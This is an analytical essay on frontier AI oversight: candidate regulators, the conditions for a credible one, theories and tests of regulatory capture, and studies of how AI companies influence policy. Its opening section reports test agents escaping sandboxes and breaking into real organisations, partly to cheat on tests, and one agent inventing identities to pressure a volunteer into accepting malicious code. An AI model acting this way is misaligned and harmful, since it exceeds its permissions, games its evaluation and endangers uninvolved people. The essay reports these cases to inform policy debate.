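# Who should oversee frontier AI: regulatory capture, political interference and the search for a credible regulator

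## What overseeing frontier AI involves and who could do it

Frontier AI usually refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These systems can write, program and, as "agents", carry out long tasks on a computer with little human direction. Very few companies build them, mainly because of the expense. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, estimate that such systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and that between five and ten American firms produce them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, counted roughly five. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

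An overseer of frontier AI is any public or private body that sets rules for the companies developing it, tests their models or enforces requirements on them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that by July 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a plan for outside scrutiny of frontier models before release. They disagreed about who should make the final decision, and there is little agreement outside the companies either.

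In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped an environment meant to have no internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person told them to. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they were largely trying to cheat on the test by finding its answers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing the company's technical report, noted that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations. The two that Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed nothing. Meta reported a similar case in August, and in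 September Google confirmed three that had happened in May, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026). Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) traced the Meta and Anthropic cases to configuration errors that left the internet open, whereas OpenAI's agents found and used an unknown flaw. In all of the cases, people outside the companies bore the risk of experiments they knew nothing about. A letter to Meta from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) concluded that the incidents showed an "urgent need for federal oversight of frontier AI systems".

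### Five tasks

Overseeing frontier AI can involve setting rules, obtaining information, testing models, permitting or blocking releases, and punishing breaches. People who agree that AI companies need oversight may have different jobs in mind, and a body that is good at one may be bad at another.

Overseeing frontier AI involves deciding what the companies must do. After the break-ins, a person familiar with the matter told Axios, as Sabin reports, that the labs and Irregular, the outside firm running many of the tests, had never fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. It is also hard to decide whom a rule should cover. California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. That same month OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at mathematics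 and programming. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill would almost certainly not have covered it. They would instead define coverage by company, for example by its yearly spending on AI research. Whoever writes the rules needs technical knowledge and the freedom to revise them quickly.

Rules are of little use to an overseer that cannot find out what the companies are doing. In these incidents, the facts were slow to emerge even inside the firms. One team at OpenAI had seen some of the agents' unauthorised activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp its significance. Anthropic at first blamed its own cases mainly on faulty test set-ups. It withdrew that explanation in September, having concluded that its models had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had acted recklessly. It had also found a fourth incident,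 in records its original search had missed, while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Preparing for outside review thus helped bring that incident to light. Google confirmed its incidents about seven weeks after Irregular says it notified the labs concerned, and The Wall Street Journal reported them first.

Testing frontier models is a specialised craft, and still an immature one. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, point out that there is no settled science of assessing these models, that models soon reach the top scores on standard tests, and that a certificate given today may not fit a system that changes next month. Anthropic conceded that its audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour as serious as it later found. Public testers also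 make mistakes. The *Incident Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July 2026. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to press a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. But AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on, and it admitted that it had not reconsidered that choice fast enough as models improved. The report makes it hard to believe that moving the tests out of the companies would, by itself, have prevented the summer's break-ins.

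A tester who finds something alarming may have no authority to act on it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and observes that different parties hold them, with nothing connecting them. Evaluators can warn, but companies decide what to do. One proposed US framework would write this division into law. Developers would have to submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, but CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline the developer could go ahead. The Institute for Security and Technology remarked that such a requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI has the staff to keep up.

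The remaining task is punishment, which often falls to yet another institution. SB 1047 would have left it to California's attorney general, who could have sought damages in court from a developer whose carelessness led to a catastrophe. The threat of a penalty may deter developers, but a penalty imposed after the harm cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already copied.

An imaginary case may help to show how different bodies could share the tasks of oversight. Suppose a company plans to release a new model on 1 March. Under rules written by a public standards agency, the company must have the model tested for hacking ability and report any escape from a test environment within three days. A second government office collects those reports. A private evaluator runs the tests and finds on 20 February that the model breaks into well-defended networks far more often than the company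 had claimed. The evaluator can only record this finding. A federal commissioner has the power to stop the release, but has nine days and a small staff, and decides to allow it with the model's hacking abilities restricted. In May a newspaper reveals that the model escaped from a test in January and that the company never reported it. It is then up to a state attorney general to sue.

Every public official in this story may have acted competently, but the commissioner made the decision without the most important fact because the office that should have had it was waiting for a report that never came. Giving all five tasks to a single body could avoid such gaps, but it would also make that body much more attractive to anyone who wanted to control it.

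### The candidates

Five kinds of body have been put forward, alone or in combination:

- The company itself can write its own safety rules and police its own releases, which is roughly where Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, thinks President Trump's accord on AI leaves matters.
- A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private body, usually funded by an industry, that makes and enforces rules for it under a government agency's supervision; Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed one modelled on FINRA, which regulates US securities brokers.
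- A licensed private regulator or auditor is a firm that government authorises to regulate or inspect the companies, usually in competition with others.
- A public agency draws its powers from statute and its staff from government, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants one that could block a model's release from its first day, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft.
- An international body would set or check standards across borders, as in Sam Altman's plan for a US-led forum patterned on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

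Proposals tend to combine these candidates. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* would have a government body license every frontier model based on audits by approved private firms, which would apply standards from a neutral technical agency. It is therefore better to ask which candidate should do each task than which one should regulate AI.

### What makes a regulator credible

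A regulator is credible if people with opposed interests have good reason to believe its findings. A campaigner who wanted a model stopped should have grounds to accept a finding that it is safe enough to release, and the company's shareholders should have grounds to accept a decision to block it. A regulator needs five things to be credible in this sense.

1. Competence: it understands the models, can test them properly, and notices when a company's account of them is wrong.
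2. Access and power to act: it has a right to see models, records and staff, including models that are not yet public, and it can do something about what it sees.
3. Independence from industry: the companies cannot steer it through money, jobs or control over what it knows. The failure of this condition is regulatory capture, the steering of regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's own.
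4. Independence from partisan use: office-holders cannot turn its powers to rewarding allies or punishing opponents.
5. Accountability: it must explain its decisions to someone who can correct them.

People who design regulators agree on most of this. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) grades an oversight body on much the same points: its legal authority, its resources and expertise, and its freedom from "political or corporate influence". It treats political and corporate influence as one, but there is a good case for separating them. A regulator may be independent of the companies but entirely controlled by a president, or the reverse, and the remedies differ. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) describes an inverse of capture that proposals for AI rarely address, "the regulator itself as the threat".

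Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish accountability from mere answerability. An official who must publish reasons is answerable, but is accountable only if bad reasons can lead to a correction or a sanction.

Strength on one condition does not make up for the absence of another. A body of skilled and incorruptible scientists with no right of entry can, as Nguyen and colleagues put it, evaluate only what it is allowed to see. A more serious problem is that meeting one condition can make it harder to meet another.

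Competence and independence from industry are hard to combine. Nguyen and colleagues note that the people able to test frontier models increasingly work in the private sector. A regulator may not understand the models it examines without hiring them, but they bring the habits and friendships of their former firms, and some will hope to go back. Nguyen and colleagues propose making evaluation a profession with its own career path, which seems right but will take years.

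Access creates a similar difficulty as long as companies grant it voluntarily. METR's researchers reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any passage. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. That speaks well of both parties, but readers have only their word that the veto did not influence what the reviewers chose to write. Anthropic has since given METR much deeper access, comparable to an employee's, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*. METR can now get much more information, but no statute guarantees this access. Britain's AISI is in much the same position, even though it is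 part of a government. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that the companies may withdraw their cooperation at any time. If one refuses to share a model before release, no rule requires anyone to tell Parliament.

The obvious remedy is to give the regulator a legal right of access to models and the power to block them, but a government could also use that power against a company that has annoyed it. This risk is smaller where sharing models with government evaluators is voluntary, as it is under the formal federal scheme in the United States, but a voluntary scheme also gives less protection against dangerous models. Officials may also be tempted to be lenient, because governments are customers of the firms they would oversee. One critic of Washington's reluctance to regulate wrote in Just Security that the government depended on an AI company with which it was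 openly at odds.

Fixed terms and a separate budget could put the regulator beyond politicians' reach, but they would shield it from correction as well as abuse. If its head were timid, or wrong about how much risk the public will accept, voters would have no quick way to change course. Even OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* holds that democratic governments, not private companies alone, must ultimately determine the rules. It is hard to see how they could do so through a regulator that no elected person can influence, though a legislature might set the goals and leave individual cases to officials it cannot instruct.

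Secrecy also makes a regulator harder to hold accountable. A thorough test of a model's hacking ability may produce instructions for hacking. Publishing that evidence would help attackers, but if the regulator classifies it, outsiders cannot tell a sound decision from a captured or vindictive one. Nguyen and colleagues suggest setting tiers of disclosure before the first dangerous finding: ratings for the public, fuller results for the company concerned, and classified details for officials with clearance. They want the tiers set early because secrecy designations tend to expand when left undefined.

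## What regulatory capture is and how to recognise it

Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether an industry has captured a decision, even when nothing about the decision is secret. A safety rule may suit the largest company in an industry because that company wrote it, or because the rule is sensible and the company already complied. Wallach, in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, calls regulatory capture a "rather undisciplined political idea", and people use the term for anything from bribery to a ruling they dislike. The theory behind it is more exact, and comes largely from economists who wanted to know why governments so often seemed to protect railways, truckers and airlines from competition.

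### Stigler's argument

Economists had long favoured what they now call the public interest theory of regulation. On this view, governments regulate to correct market failures, such as monopoly prices and pollution, and regulators do so as well as their information allows. Under the theory, a rule that hurts the public is either a mistake or a side effect of pursuing some other social goal.

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries as a rule acquire the regulation that applies to them, and that it is "designed and operated primarily for" their benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* notes that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture", though the idea is associated with him.

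Stigler's argument begins with the state's power to compel people, which no company may lawfully do. This power lets the state provide benefits that companies cannot create for themselves. Stigler listed four: subsidies, barriers against new competitors, measures against rival products (butter producers would like the state to suppress margarine) and price-fixing. Companies often prefer barriers to subsidies, because a subsidy would soon attract newcomers who would take a share of it. By his figures, oil import quotas cost American consumers 5 billion dollars a year in higher prices, although 2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the oil industry.

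Voters put up with this because each policy costs them too little to be worth fighting. A rule might cost each of 100 million households five dollars a year and bring ten companies 40 million dollars each. The households lose more in total than the companies gain, but no household will spend an evening studying the rule to save five dollars, while each company will hire lobbyists. Elections do little to help, since voters choose representatives every few years and cannot vote on oil quotas alone. A politician who turns down ten industries makes ten determined opponents, while voters hardly notice the small amount each refusal saves them.

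The industry then offers a political party the votes and resources it needs in exchange for what the industry wants. Every member of an industry gains from a favourable law whether or not it helped pay for the campaign, so each is tempted to leave the work to the others. An industry with only a few large members has an advantage, because each has so much at stake that the temptation is weaker. Stigler offered this last point only as a plausible conjecture. It fits frontier AI well, because a handful of rich companies would feel the cost of any rule immediately, while the millions of people it protects may never learn that it did.

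Stigler's evidence was more mixed than his conclusion suggests. In the early 1930s, trucks were starting to take freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a load of 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. Across the states, Stigler found that weight limits for four-wheel trucks were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where railways mostly carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks, and where the roads were good. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation. But a regulator acting in the public interest would also consider road quality. Stigler also tested whether large and urban occupations obtained licensing laws earlier than others. Over half of the estimates were statistically insignificant, and he conceded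 that the results were "not robust".

Fifty years after Stigler's article appeared, a reassessment in the online magazine ProMarket listed overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Stigler's colleague Sam Peltzman later defended the broad insight in less absolute terms, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Stigler himself saw limits to what an industry could get, partly because small firms carry more weight in politics than in the market. Under the oil quotas of 1959, for example, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 per cent of their daily needs and the largest only 3.8 per cent.

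George Stigler's practical advice has held up better than his claim that regulation, as a rule, mainly benefits the regulated industry. He thought economists who criticised the Interstate Commerce Commission for favouring the railways were like people who criticise a grocer for selling groceries. To get a different commission, he argued, reformers would have to change its political support and reward the commissioners for something other than their services to the carriers.

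### What a regulator can hide

Stigler wrote mainly about industries and politicians, and said little about the officials in between. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole put the regulator at the centre in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, a 1988 working paper published in a journal in 1991. Their model has three parties. Congress decides how much to pay a monopoly without knowing whether its costs are high or low, which the firm does know. An agency investigates for Congress and either discovers the truth or finds nothing. It cannot forge evidence, but it can hide what it discovers by claiming to have found nothing, and Congress cannot tell the difference.

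A firm with low costs gains from that claim. While Congress is ignorant, it must offer terms that even a high-cost firm could accept, and the low-cost firm pockets the difference. The firm would therefore give up anything up to that amount to keep the agency quiet. But influence is an inefficient way of spending money. Bribes can lead to prison, and a favour is usually worth less to the official who receives it than to the firm that pays for it. Laffont and Tirole write the firm's cost of giving the official one dollar's worth of value as 1 + λ dollars, where λ (lambda) measures the waste. The official has no reason to hide the finding as long as

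reward for honesty ≥ firm's stake ÷ (1 + λ)

The reward here is the difference between what the official gets for reporting the finding and what the official gets for reporting nothing.

Suppose, using illustrative figures, that an official finds a fault in a new AI model and that reporting it would cost the company $400 million in delay. The company must spend five dollars to give the official one dollar's worth of benefit, so 1 + λ is 5. If it spent the whole $400 million, the official would receive the equivalent of $80 million. To prevent the company from buying the official's silence, honest reporting must therefore be worth at least $80 million to the official.

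No public salary comes close to that, although fear of prosecution and pride in the job also count towards the reward. Lowering the other two numbers is more practical. If the finding led to a shorter delay costing 100 million dollars, the reward for honesty would need to be only 20 million. The required reward would also fall to 20 million if the stake stayed at 400 million but strict rules on gifts and later employment let only one dollar in twenty through. Both changes together would bring it down to 5 million.

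Laffont and Tirole conclude that a legislature should reduce the stakes as well as reward the agency. In their setting, Congress does this by paying the firm on terms closer to simple reimbursement of its costs, which gives the firm less to gain from secrecy but also less reason to become efficient. A regulator of AI might lower the stakes by testing models early in development, when a bad result would set a company back a few weeks instead of stopping a launch. This approach has a limit, because the high stakes are what make a power to block dangerous models valuable. A second informant who might reveal the same finding would also make it harder for a company to buy the regulator's silence.

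Less obviously, the paper finds that an interest group has more power when it wants information hidden from the legislature than when it wants it revealed, because hiding information is the only favour the agency can sell. Laffont and Tirole imagine environmentalists who want a polluting factory to produce less. If the agency finds that the factory's costs are high and hides this, Congress orders less output than it would if it knew, which suits the environmentalists. If the agency finds that the costs are low and hides that, output stays the same but the firm keeps its extra profit. To give the environmentalists less reason to buy silence, an uninformed Congress orders more output from a high-cost factory than it otherwise would, and the terms it must then offer leave a low-cost firm with a larger profit. As long as Congress cannot do without the factory, better organised environmentalists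 can therefore raise the firm's profits, so opposing lobbies do not necessarily cancel each other out.

The model assumes that Congress faithfully serves the public, which Laffont and Tirole acknowledge is an oversimplification, and that evidence, once found, is beyond dispute. Evidence about frontier AI is usually open to dispute, so an official who wanted to help a company could often call a worrying test unreliable rather than suppress its result.

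### Kinds and degrees of capture

In Laffont and Tirole's model, the official knows the truth and gets something for hiding it. This is material capture, which works through what officials stand to gain or lose. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006), a survey of the research, covers coercive pressure and the revolving door, by which staff move between regulator and industry. Laffont and Tirole thought that cash bribes were uncommon and hopes of a later job far more pervasive. A company can also spare an agency public criticism, or help politicians who have influence over the agency. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) explains why a firm may prefer offering jobs to paying bribes. A bribe has to stay hidden, but a former official's well-paid job is public and assures serving officials that the firm rewards leniency. Even an official who wants to serve the public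 may give way to threats of a lawsuit or political retaliation.

Information capture occurs when a regulator depends on the industry for what it knows, and so comes to see what the industry chooses to show. It can happen without anyone tempting or threatening an official. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner also used the term for the opposite tactic, in which companies overwhelm an agency with more technical material than it or its critics can digest. Depending on an industry for knowledge is not always capture. Moss and Carpenter, in *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a 2014 book on the subject, describe a model by the political scientist Nolan McCarty in which regulators of a complex industry honestly pursue the public interest but make decisions that favour the industry, because only the companies have the necessary knowledge. The result may still be better for the public than banning the activity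 or leaving it unregulated.

In cultural capture, the official comes to share the industry's outlook. James Kwak developed the idea in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* to explain why American regulators were so lenient with banks before 2008. According to ProMarket's summary, he argues that the banks went beyond appeals to self-interest and convinced regulators that deregulation was good for the public. In his account, regulators more readily accept the views of people they see as members of their own group, people whose status they look up to, and people they know socially. Li (2023), in *Regulatory capture's third face of power*, also offers a cultural account, based on her fieldwork on digital trade rules in international agreements. Cultural capture seems a particular danger where regulators and companies recruit from the same small profession, as they do in AI. It is also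 the hardest kind to police, because gift bans and waiting periods before taking an industry job don't change what officials sincerely believe.

Capture also varies in degree. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) calls it weak when special interests reduce the value of regulation but the public is still better off than it would be with none. Capture is strong when the public would do better to abolish the regulation or replace it entirely. Suppose rules bring benefits of $10 billion and cost $4 billion to run and obey. If capture destroys $3 billion of the benefits, the public still gains $3 billion, so the capture is weak. If it destroys $7 billion, the public loses $1 billion, so the capture is strong. Carpenter and Moss suspect that strong capture is quite rare. On this definition, a regulator who cared only about the industry could still be only weakly captured,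 provided the rules did more good than harm. In an article for ProMarket, however, Carpenter reserved "strong" for cases in which the industry in effect writes and carries out the policy, which is a measure of influence rather than harm.

The distinction matters because evidence of capture supports abolition only if the capture is strong, although critics of regulation often argue for abolition without establishing that. Even when capture is strong, the case for abolition depends on what the industry wanted. Stigler had in mind companies that used rules to keep out competitors. Carpenter and Moss add corrosive capture, in which companies get rules removed, weakened or left unenforced. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for example, two federal banking agencies declared that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. Carpenter and Moss consider this a plausible but unproven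 case of capture. Deregulation would make corrosive capture worse by removing the rules that remain. A government might have to replace the regulator instead, as the United States did with its offshore drilling agency, the Minerals Management Service, after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010.

Moss and Carpenter think corrosive capture is now probably much more common than the kind Stigler described. The jurist Richard Posner, who contributed a chapter to their book, concludes from the same change that the word "capture" no longer fits, because companies that merely want lighter rules are not taking control of a regulator. Carpenter and Moss's broader usage seems better here, if only because AI companies could lobby for either kind of capture.

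### A test for capture

Stigler recommended inferring a regulation's purpose from its effects, on the reasoning that it was meant to benefit whoever gained. The economist Roger Noll pointed out that every regulation moves income from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will find them, whether or not the regulation was meant to benefit them.

Carpenter and Moss demand more. A person who claims that an industry has captured a regulator should show three things:

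1. An account of the public interest that is definite enough for others to dispute and, if it is wrong, refute.
2. A shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's.
3. Action by the industry, with the intent to bring about the shift, and effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

The public interest is the most contentious of these. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that investigators could look for it in statutes that a legislature has passed and the courts have upheld. That gives them a standard, but it misses cases in which the industry has shaped the statute itself. *Regulatory Capture Recaptured*, a review of the book, notes that Carpenter separates statutory capture from agency capture and looks for different signs of each.

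Most claims of capture fail on the third point. In 1892 the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision and would, with age, come to take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since, but Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only what one interested lawyer expected the commission to do.

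Another often-cited example of capture is the Federal Radio Commission's refusal in 1927 to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting. Later writers attributed the decision to established stations that wanted to keep out rivals. Moss and Jonathan Decker checked the records and found no sign that the stations had exerted improper influence. The stations didn't need to, because listeners and radio manufacturers wanted the same decision.

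Regulatory failure has many causes besides capture. The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* mentions laziness, shortsightedness and incompetence, any of which can leave one group better off at another's expense. Elected politicians may also have asked for what the agency did. Christopher Carrigan's study of the Minerals Management Service found that industry pressure was real, but that voters and legislators had pushed the agency in the same direction and given it aims that were hard to reconcile. Accusations of capture can also be self-interested. *Regulatory Capture's Self-Serving Application* (Yackee, 2022) draws on 41 regulations and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and argues that organisations are more likely to call a process captured when they have failed to get what they wanted from it.

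Carpenter and Moss admit that their test will miss some real cases, because companies rarely write down an intention to harm the public. Cultural capture is especially hard to prove under this test. If regulators adopt bankers' outlook simply by working and dining with them, the banks may benefit enormously without anyone having planned it, and Carpenter and Moss would not call that capture. Their standard is reasonable for a historian accusing a particular agency, but too strict for someone designing a new one, who has good reason to guard against an influence long before anyone can prove intent.

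### The Civil Aeronautics Board

Congress created the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1938 to decide which airlines could fly between American states, on which routes and at what fares. By the time Stigler wrote, the board had not let in a single new major long-distance airline. Carpenter and Moss think the board comes closer than any other American agency to meeting their test.

The board meets the first two parts fairly easily. One can define the public interest roughly as safe travel at the lowest fares that will sustain a service, and three decades without a new major competitor are hard to square with that. In 1975 Donald Baker, a Justice Department official, told a Senate subcommittee that the fault lay in the board's wide discretion and how the board used it, and that regulators in general had tended to use their discretion in favour of the companies they regulated. But Congress had told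 the board to foster the airline industry as well as police it. Someone who takes the statute as the measure of the public interest could say that the board was protecting the airlines because that was part of its job.

The case is weaker on the third part. The airlines had a motive to keep newcomers out. But Carpenter and Moss looked for proof that the airlines acted with that intent and had enough influence to cause the policy, and they conclude that such proof "remains elusive".

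The later history of the Civil Aeronautics Board suggests that capture need not be permanent. In the mid-1970s the board began to loosen its own controls. In 1977 President Carter appointed Alfred Kahn, an economist who favoured competition, to chair it. Under Kahn the board approved discount fares and opened routes, and he urged Congress to end most of the board's powers. Congress did so in 1978, against the wishes of most large airlines, and the board closed at the end of 1984.

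An agency that existed only to serve the airlines would not have behaved like this. A defender of Stigler could fairly answer that political support for the board had changed, which is exactly what Stigler thought it would take. But if Senate hearings and a few appointments can turn a regulator against its industry within a few years, capture looks less like a law of politics than something politicians can reverse. In this case they reversed it through the power to choose the board's leaders, and a president could use the same power to make a strict regulator lenient.

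### The Food and Drug Administration

The FDA decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States. Its statute sets an unusually clear benchmark: a drug must be safe and must work. Large companies gain some advantage from the rules because they can bear the high cost of proving this far better than small innovators can, as Conversable Economist notes. That advantage is not enough to show capture. Good evidence may simply be expensive, and a critic would still have to show that the FDA had departed from its statute and that the companies had caused it to do so. Moss and Carpenter cite Carpenter's earlier mathematical work on product approval, in which large firms have an advantage even though they have not captured the regulator.

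In *Reputation and Power* (2010), Carpenter argues that the FDA has often resisted the drug industry because the agency's power rests on its reputation. Doctors prescribe the drugs it approves because they trust its judgement, and Congress and the courts defer to it for much the same reason. Its officials therefore have a strong motive to avoid mistakes that would destroy that trust. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide despite repeated pressure from the company that wanted to sell it. The drug turned out to have caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, most of them in other countries, and Kelsey's refusal became central to the agency's public standing.

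In Laffont and Tirole's terms, reputation raises the value of honesty to the official. A reviewer who conceals a fatal side effect to get a future job risks public disgrace for himself and his uninvolved colleagues, which gives reviewers a reason to watch one another. The FDA also has a legal advantage, because a company must produce evidence before it can sell a drug, and an official who lacks information can withhold approval. Moss and Carpenter name American drug regulation as a case in which the information that regulation generates outweighs the regulator's dependence on the industry. Britain's AISI has no comparable legal power and sees unreleased models only with the companies' consent.

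An agency's concern for its reputation does not always serve the public. Newspapers report on patients harmed by a bad drug but usually not on those who die waiting for a good one, so an agency that wants to protect its name may approve drugs too slowly. Concern for reputation also does not protect all of an agency's work from capture. In ProMarket, Carpenter described the FDA's regulation of medical devices as a case of weak capture.

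A regulator's reputation also takes time to build, and the fear of losing it depends on people being able to see failures and trace them to the regulator. Thalidomide's effects were visible, and doctors could link them to a single product. If an AI overseer wrongly cleared a model and the evidence stayed classified, its officials would have much less reason to fear for their reputation.

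## How AI companies influence the rules made for them

Few governments yet have a frontier AI regulator that could be captured. The companies have mostly tried to influence legislators and officials who are still deciding which risks a law should cover, how strict it should be, and whether there should be one at all. Carpenter and Moss's test is therefore hard to apply, because it requires a shift in policy and much of this field has had little policy so far.

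### What policy experts report

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the first systematic study of regulatory capture in American AI policy. It is based on 17 interviews, held in January and February 2024, with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four of the interviews were with Europeans, and none were with anyone who worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

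Wei and colleagues, who adapt their definition of capture partly from Carpenter's, distinguish capture in what the rules require, how officials enforce them, and how government sets up the institutions in charge. Their interviewees worried mostly about what the rules require, and most feared rules that were too weak, or no rules at all. Their examples included an exemption written for particular companies, and duties that fall on the businesses using a model but not on its developer. On enforcement, one interviewee recalled that the authorities had failed for years to apply old anti-discrimination rules to racially targeted housing advertisements on Facebook. None of them thought companies were trying to shape the institutions at the time.

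The interviewees named these channels of influence most often:

| Channel | How it works | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding, and lending computing power to, researchers whom policymakers consult | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts about models, or releasing only flattering ones | 9 |
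| Status | Benefiting from policymakers' deference to engineers and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing what journalists report | 7 |

AI companies can set the agenda simply by telling every official that regulation would hand victory to China. They can also steer the discussion towards technical details. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to fight in the "technical weeds", and compared the experience to arguing with the military about strategy using the military's own statistics.

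Interviews are a good way to learn about private dinners and unrecorded phone calls, which leave little other evidence, but they cannot show how often a tactic works. The figure of 15 out of 17 is the number of interviews in which experts thought agenda-setting important. Wei had shown them a list of possible mechanisms before asking, which may have prompted some of the answers. The study also left out company lobbyists, who might have described requests that failed.

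The interviews show how hard it is to satisfy the first part of the capture test. The experts gave 14 different goals for AI regulation, and only preventing harm came up in more than half of the interviews. Most of the experts did not believe that industry had captured American AI policy, though many were uneasy about how much influence it had.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, take a much darker view and want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. They searched 100 news articles for 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances. The most common were attempts to influence public debate and what they call "elusion of law", which includes violations and contentious readings of privacy, copyright, labour and antitrust law. But a company can break a privacy law without having captured the privacy regulator, and may even break it because the regulator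 refused to accommodate the company. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to measure the extent of capture, and their count partly reflects what journalists find worth reporting. Their list of mechanisms is useful as a guide to what to look for.

### Who supplies the evidence

American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite public comments, and consider them. This gives companies an obvious opportunity to overwhelm an agency with technical material, the tactic Wendy Wagner described.

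In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this influence. They gathered 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from 10 federal agencies, and kept 2,664 after dropping duplicates and anything shorter than two pages. They used a language model to extract every source cited in the comments and checked the model's output against comments they had labelled by hand. They then compared different kinds of commenter, holding comment length constant.

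Businesses were the largest group, with 709 comments, but they cited less than any other kind of organisation. The statistical model predicts about four citations in a business comment of typical length, and nine or ten in one from a university or a civil society group. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mainly on websites. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour, in which firms speak from experience and their associations make the legal case.

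They found no reliable difference in how often businesses and others cited their own work. They had also expected businesses to do this more, as food companies had in an earlier study of public health consultations. Just 38 organisations accounted for 55 per cent of all self-citations, and of those, 13 were civil society groups and 10 were businesses. When businesses cited their own research, 64 per cent of it had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5 per cent for universities. That is weak evidence of poor quality, since AI researchers of every kind routinely circulate papers before review.

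Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the theory of information capture. Their result counts against the idea that companies win by burying agencies in research papers, but it does not settle the matter. The main comparison holds the length of comments constant, although length is part of how companies overload an agency. The study also left out supplementary attachments, where some of the longest material would be. And a company's most persuasive evidence may be an unpublished test result that cites nothing. For the capture test, the study describes an attempt to influence policy, but it cannot show whether any of these comments changed a rule, because many of the agencies' proposals have not yet led to one.

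Companies may gain more from how officials understand AI safety than from how many company papers officials cite. Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), as Tran and colleagues summarise it, that technical claims about safety can redirect oversight toward voluntary standards that favour AI companies. Suppose a legislature is considering whether to require inspections of new models. A company publishes its own safety tests, reports that its models pass them and offers to keep testing. Legislators may then settle for a promise to follow the company's method, and the company will have chosen both the tests and the pass mark. Some experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed had this worry about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules the company wrote for itself, and about the voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023.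 One said that such announcements in effect set the agenda for regulation.

The same research can support the opposite conclusion, because a test that reveals a dangerous ability gives legislators a reason to act. Anthropic, which publishes much safety research, also pays for campaigns in favour of stricter rules. Anyone alleging capture would need to identify a rule that legislators gave up. Without such an example, Yew and Judge's argument is a good reason to have outsiders choose the tests, but it doesn't prove that companies have captured anyone.

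### Lobbyists and election money

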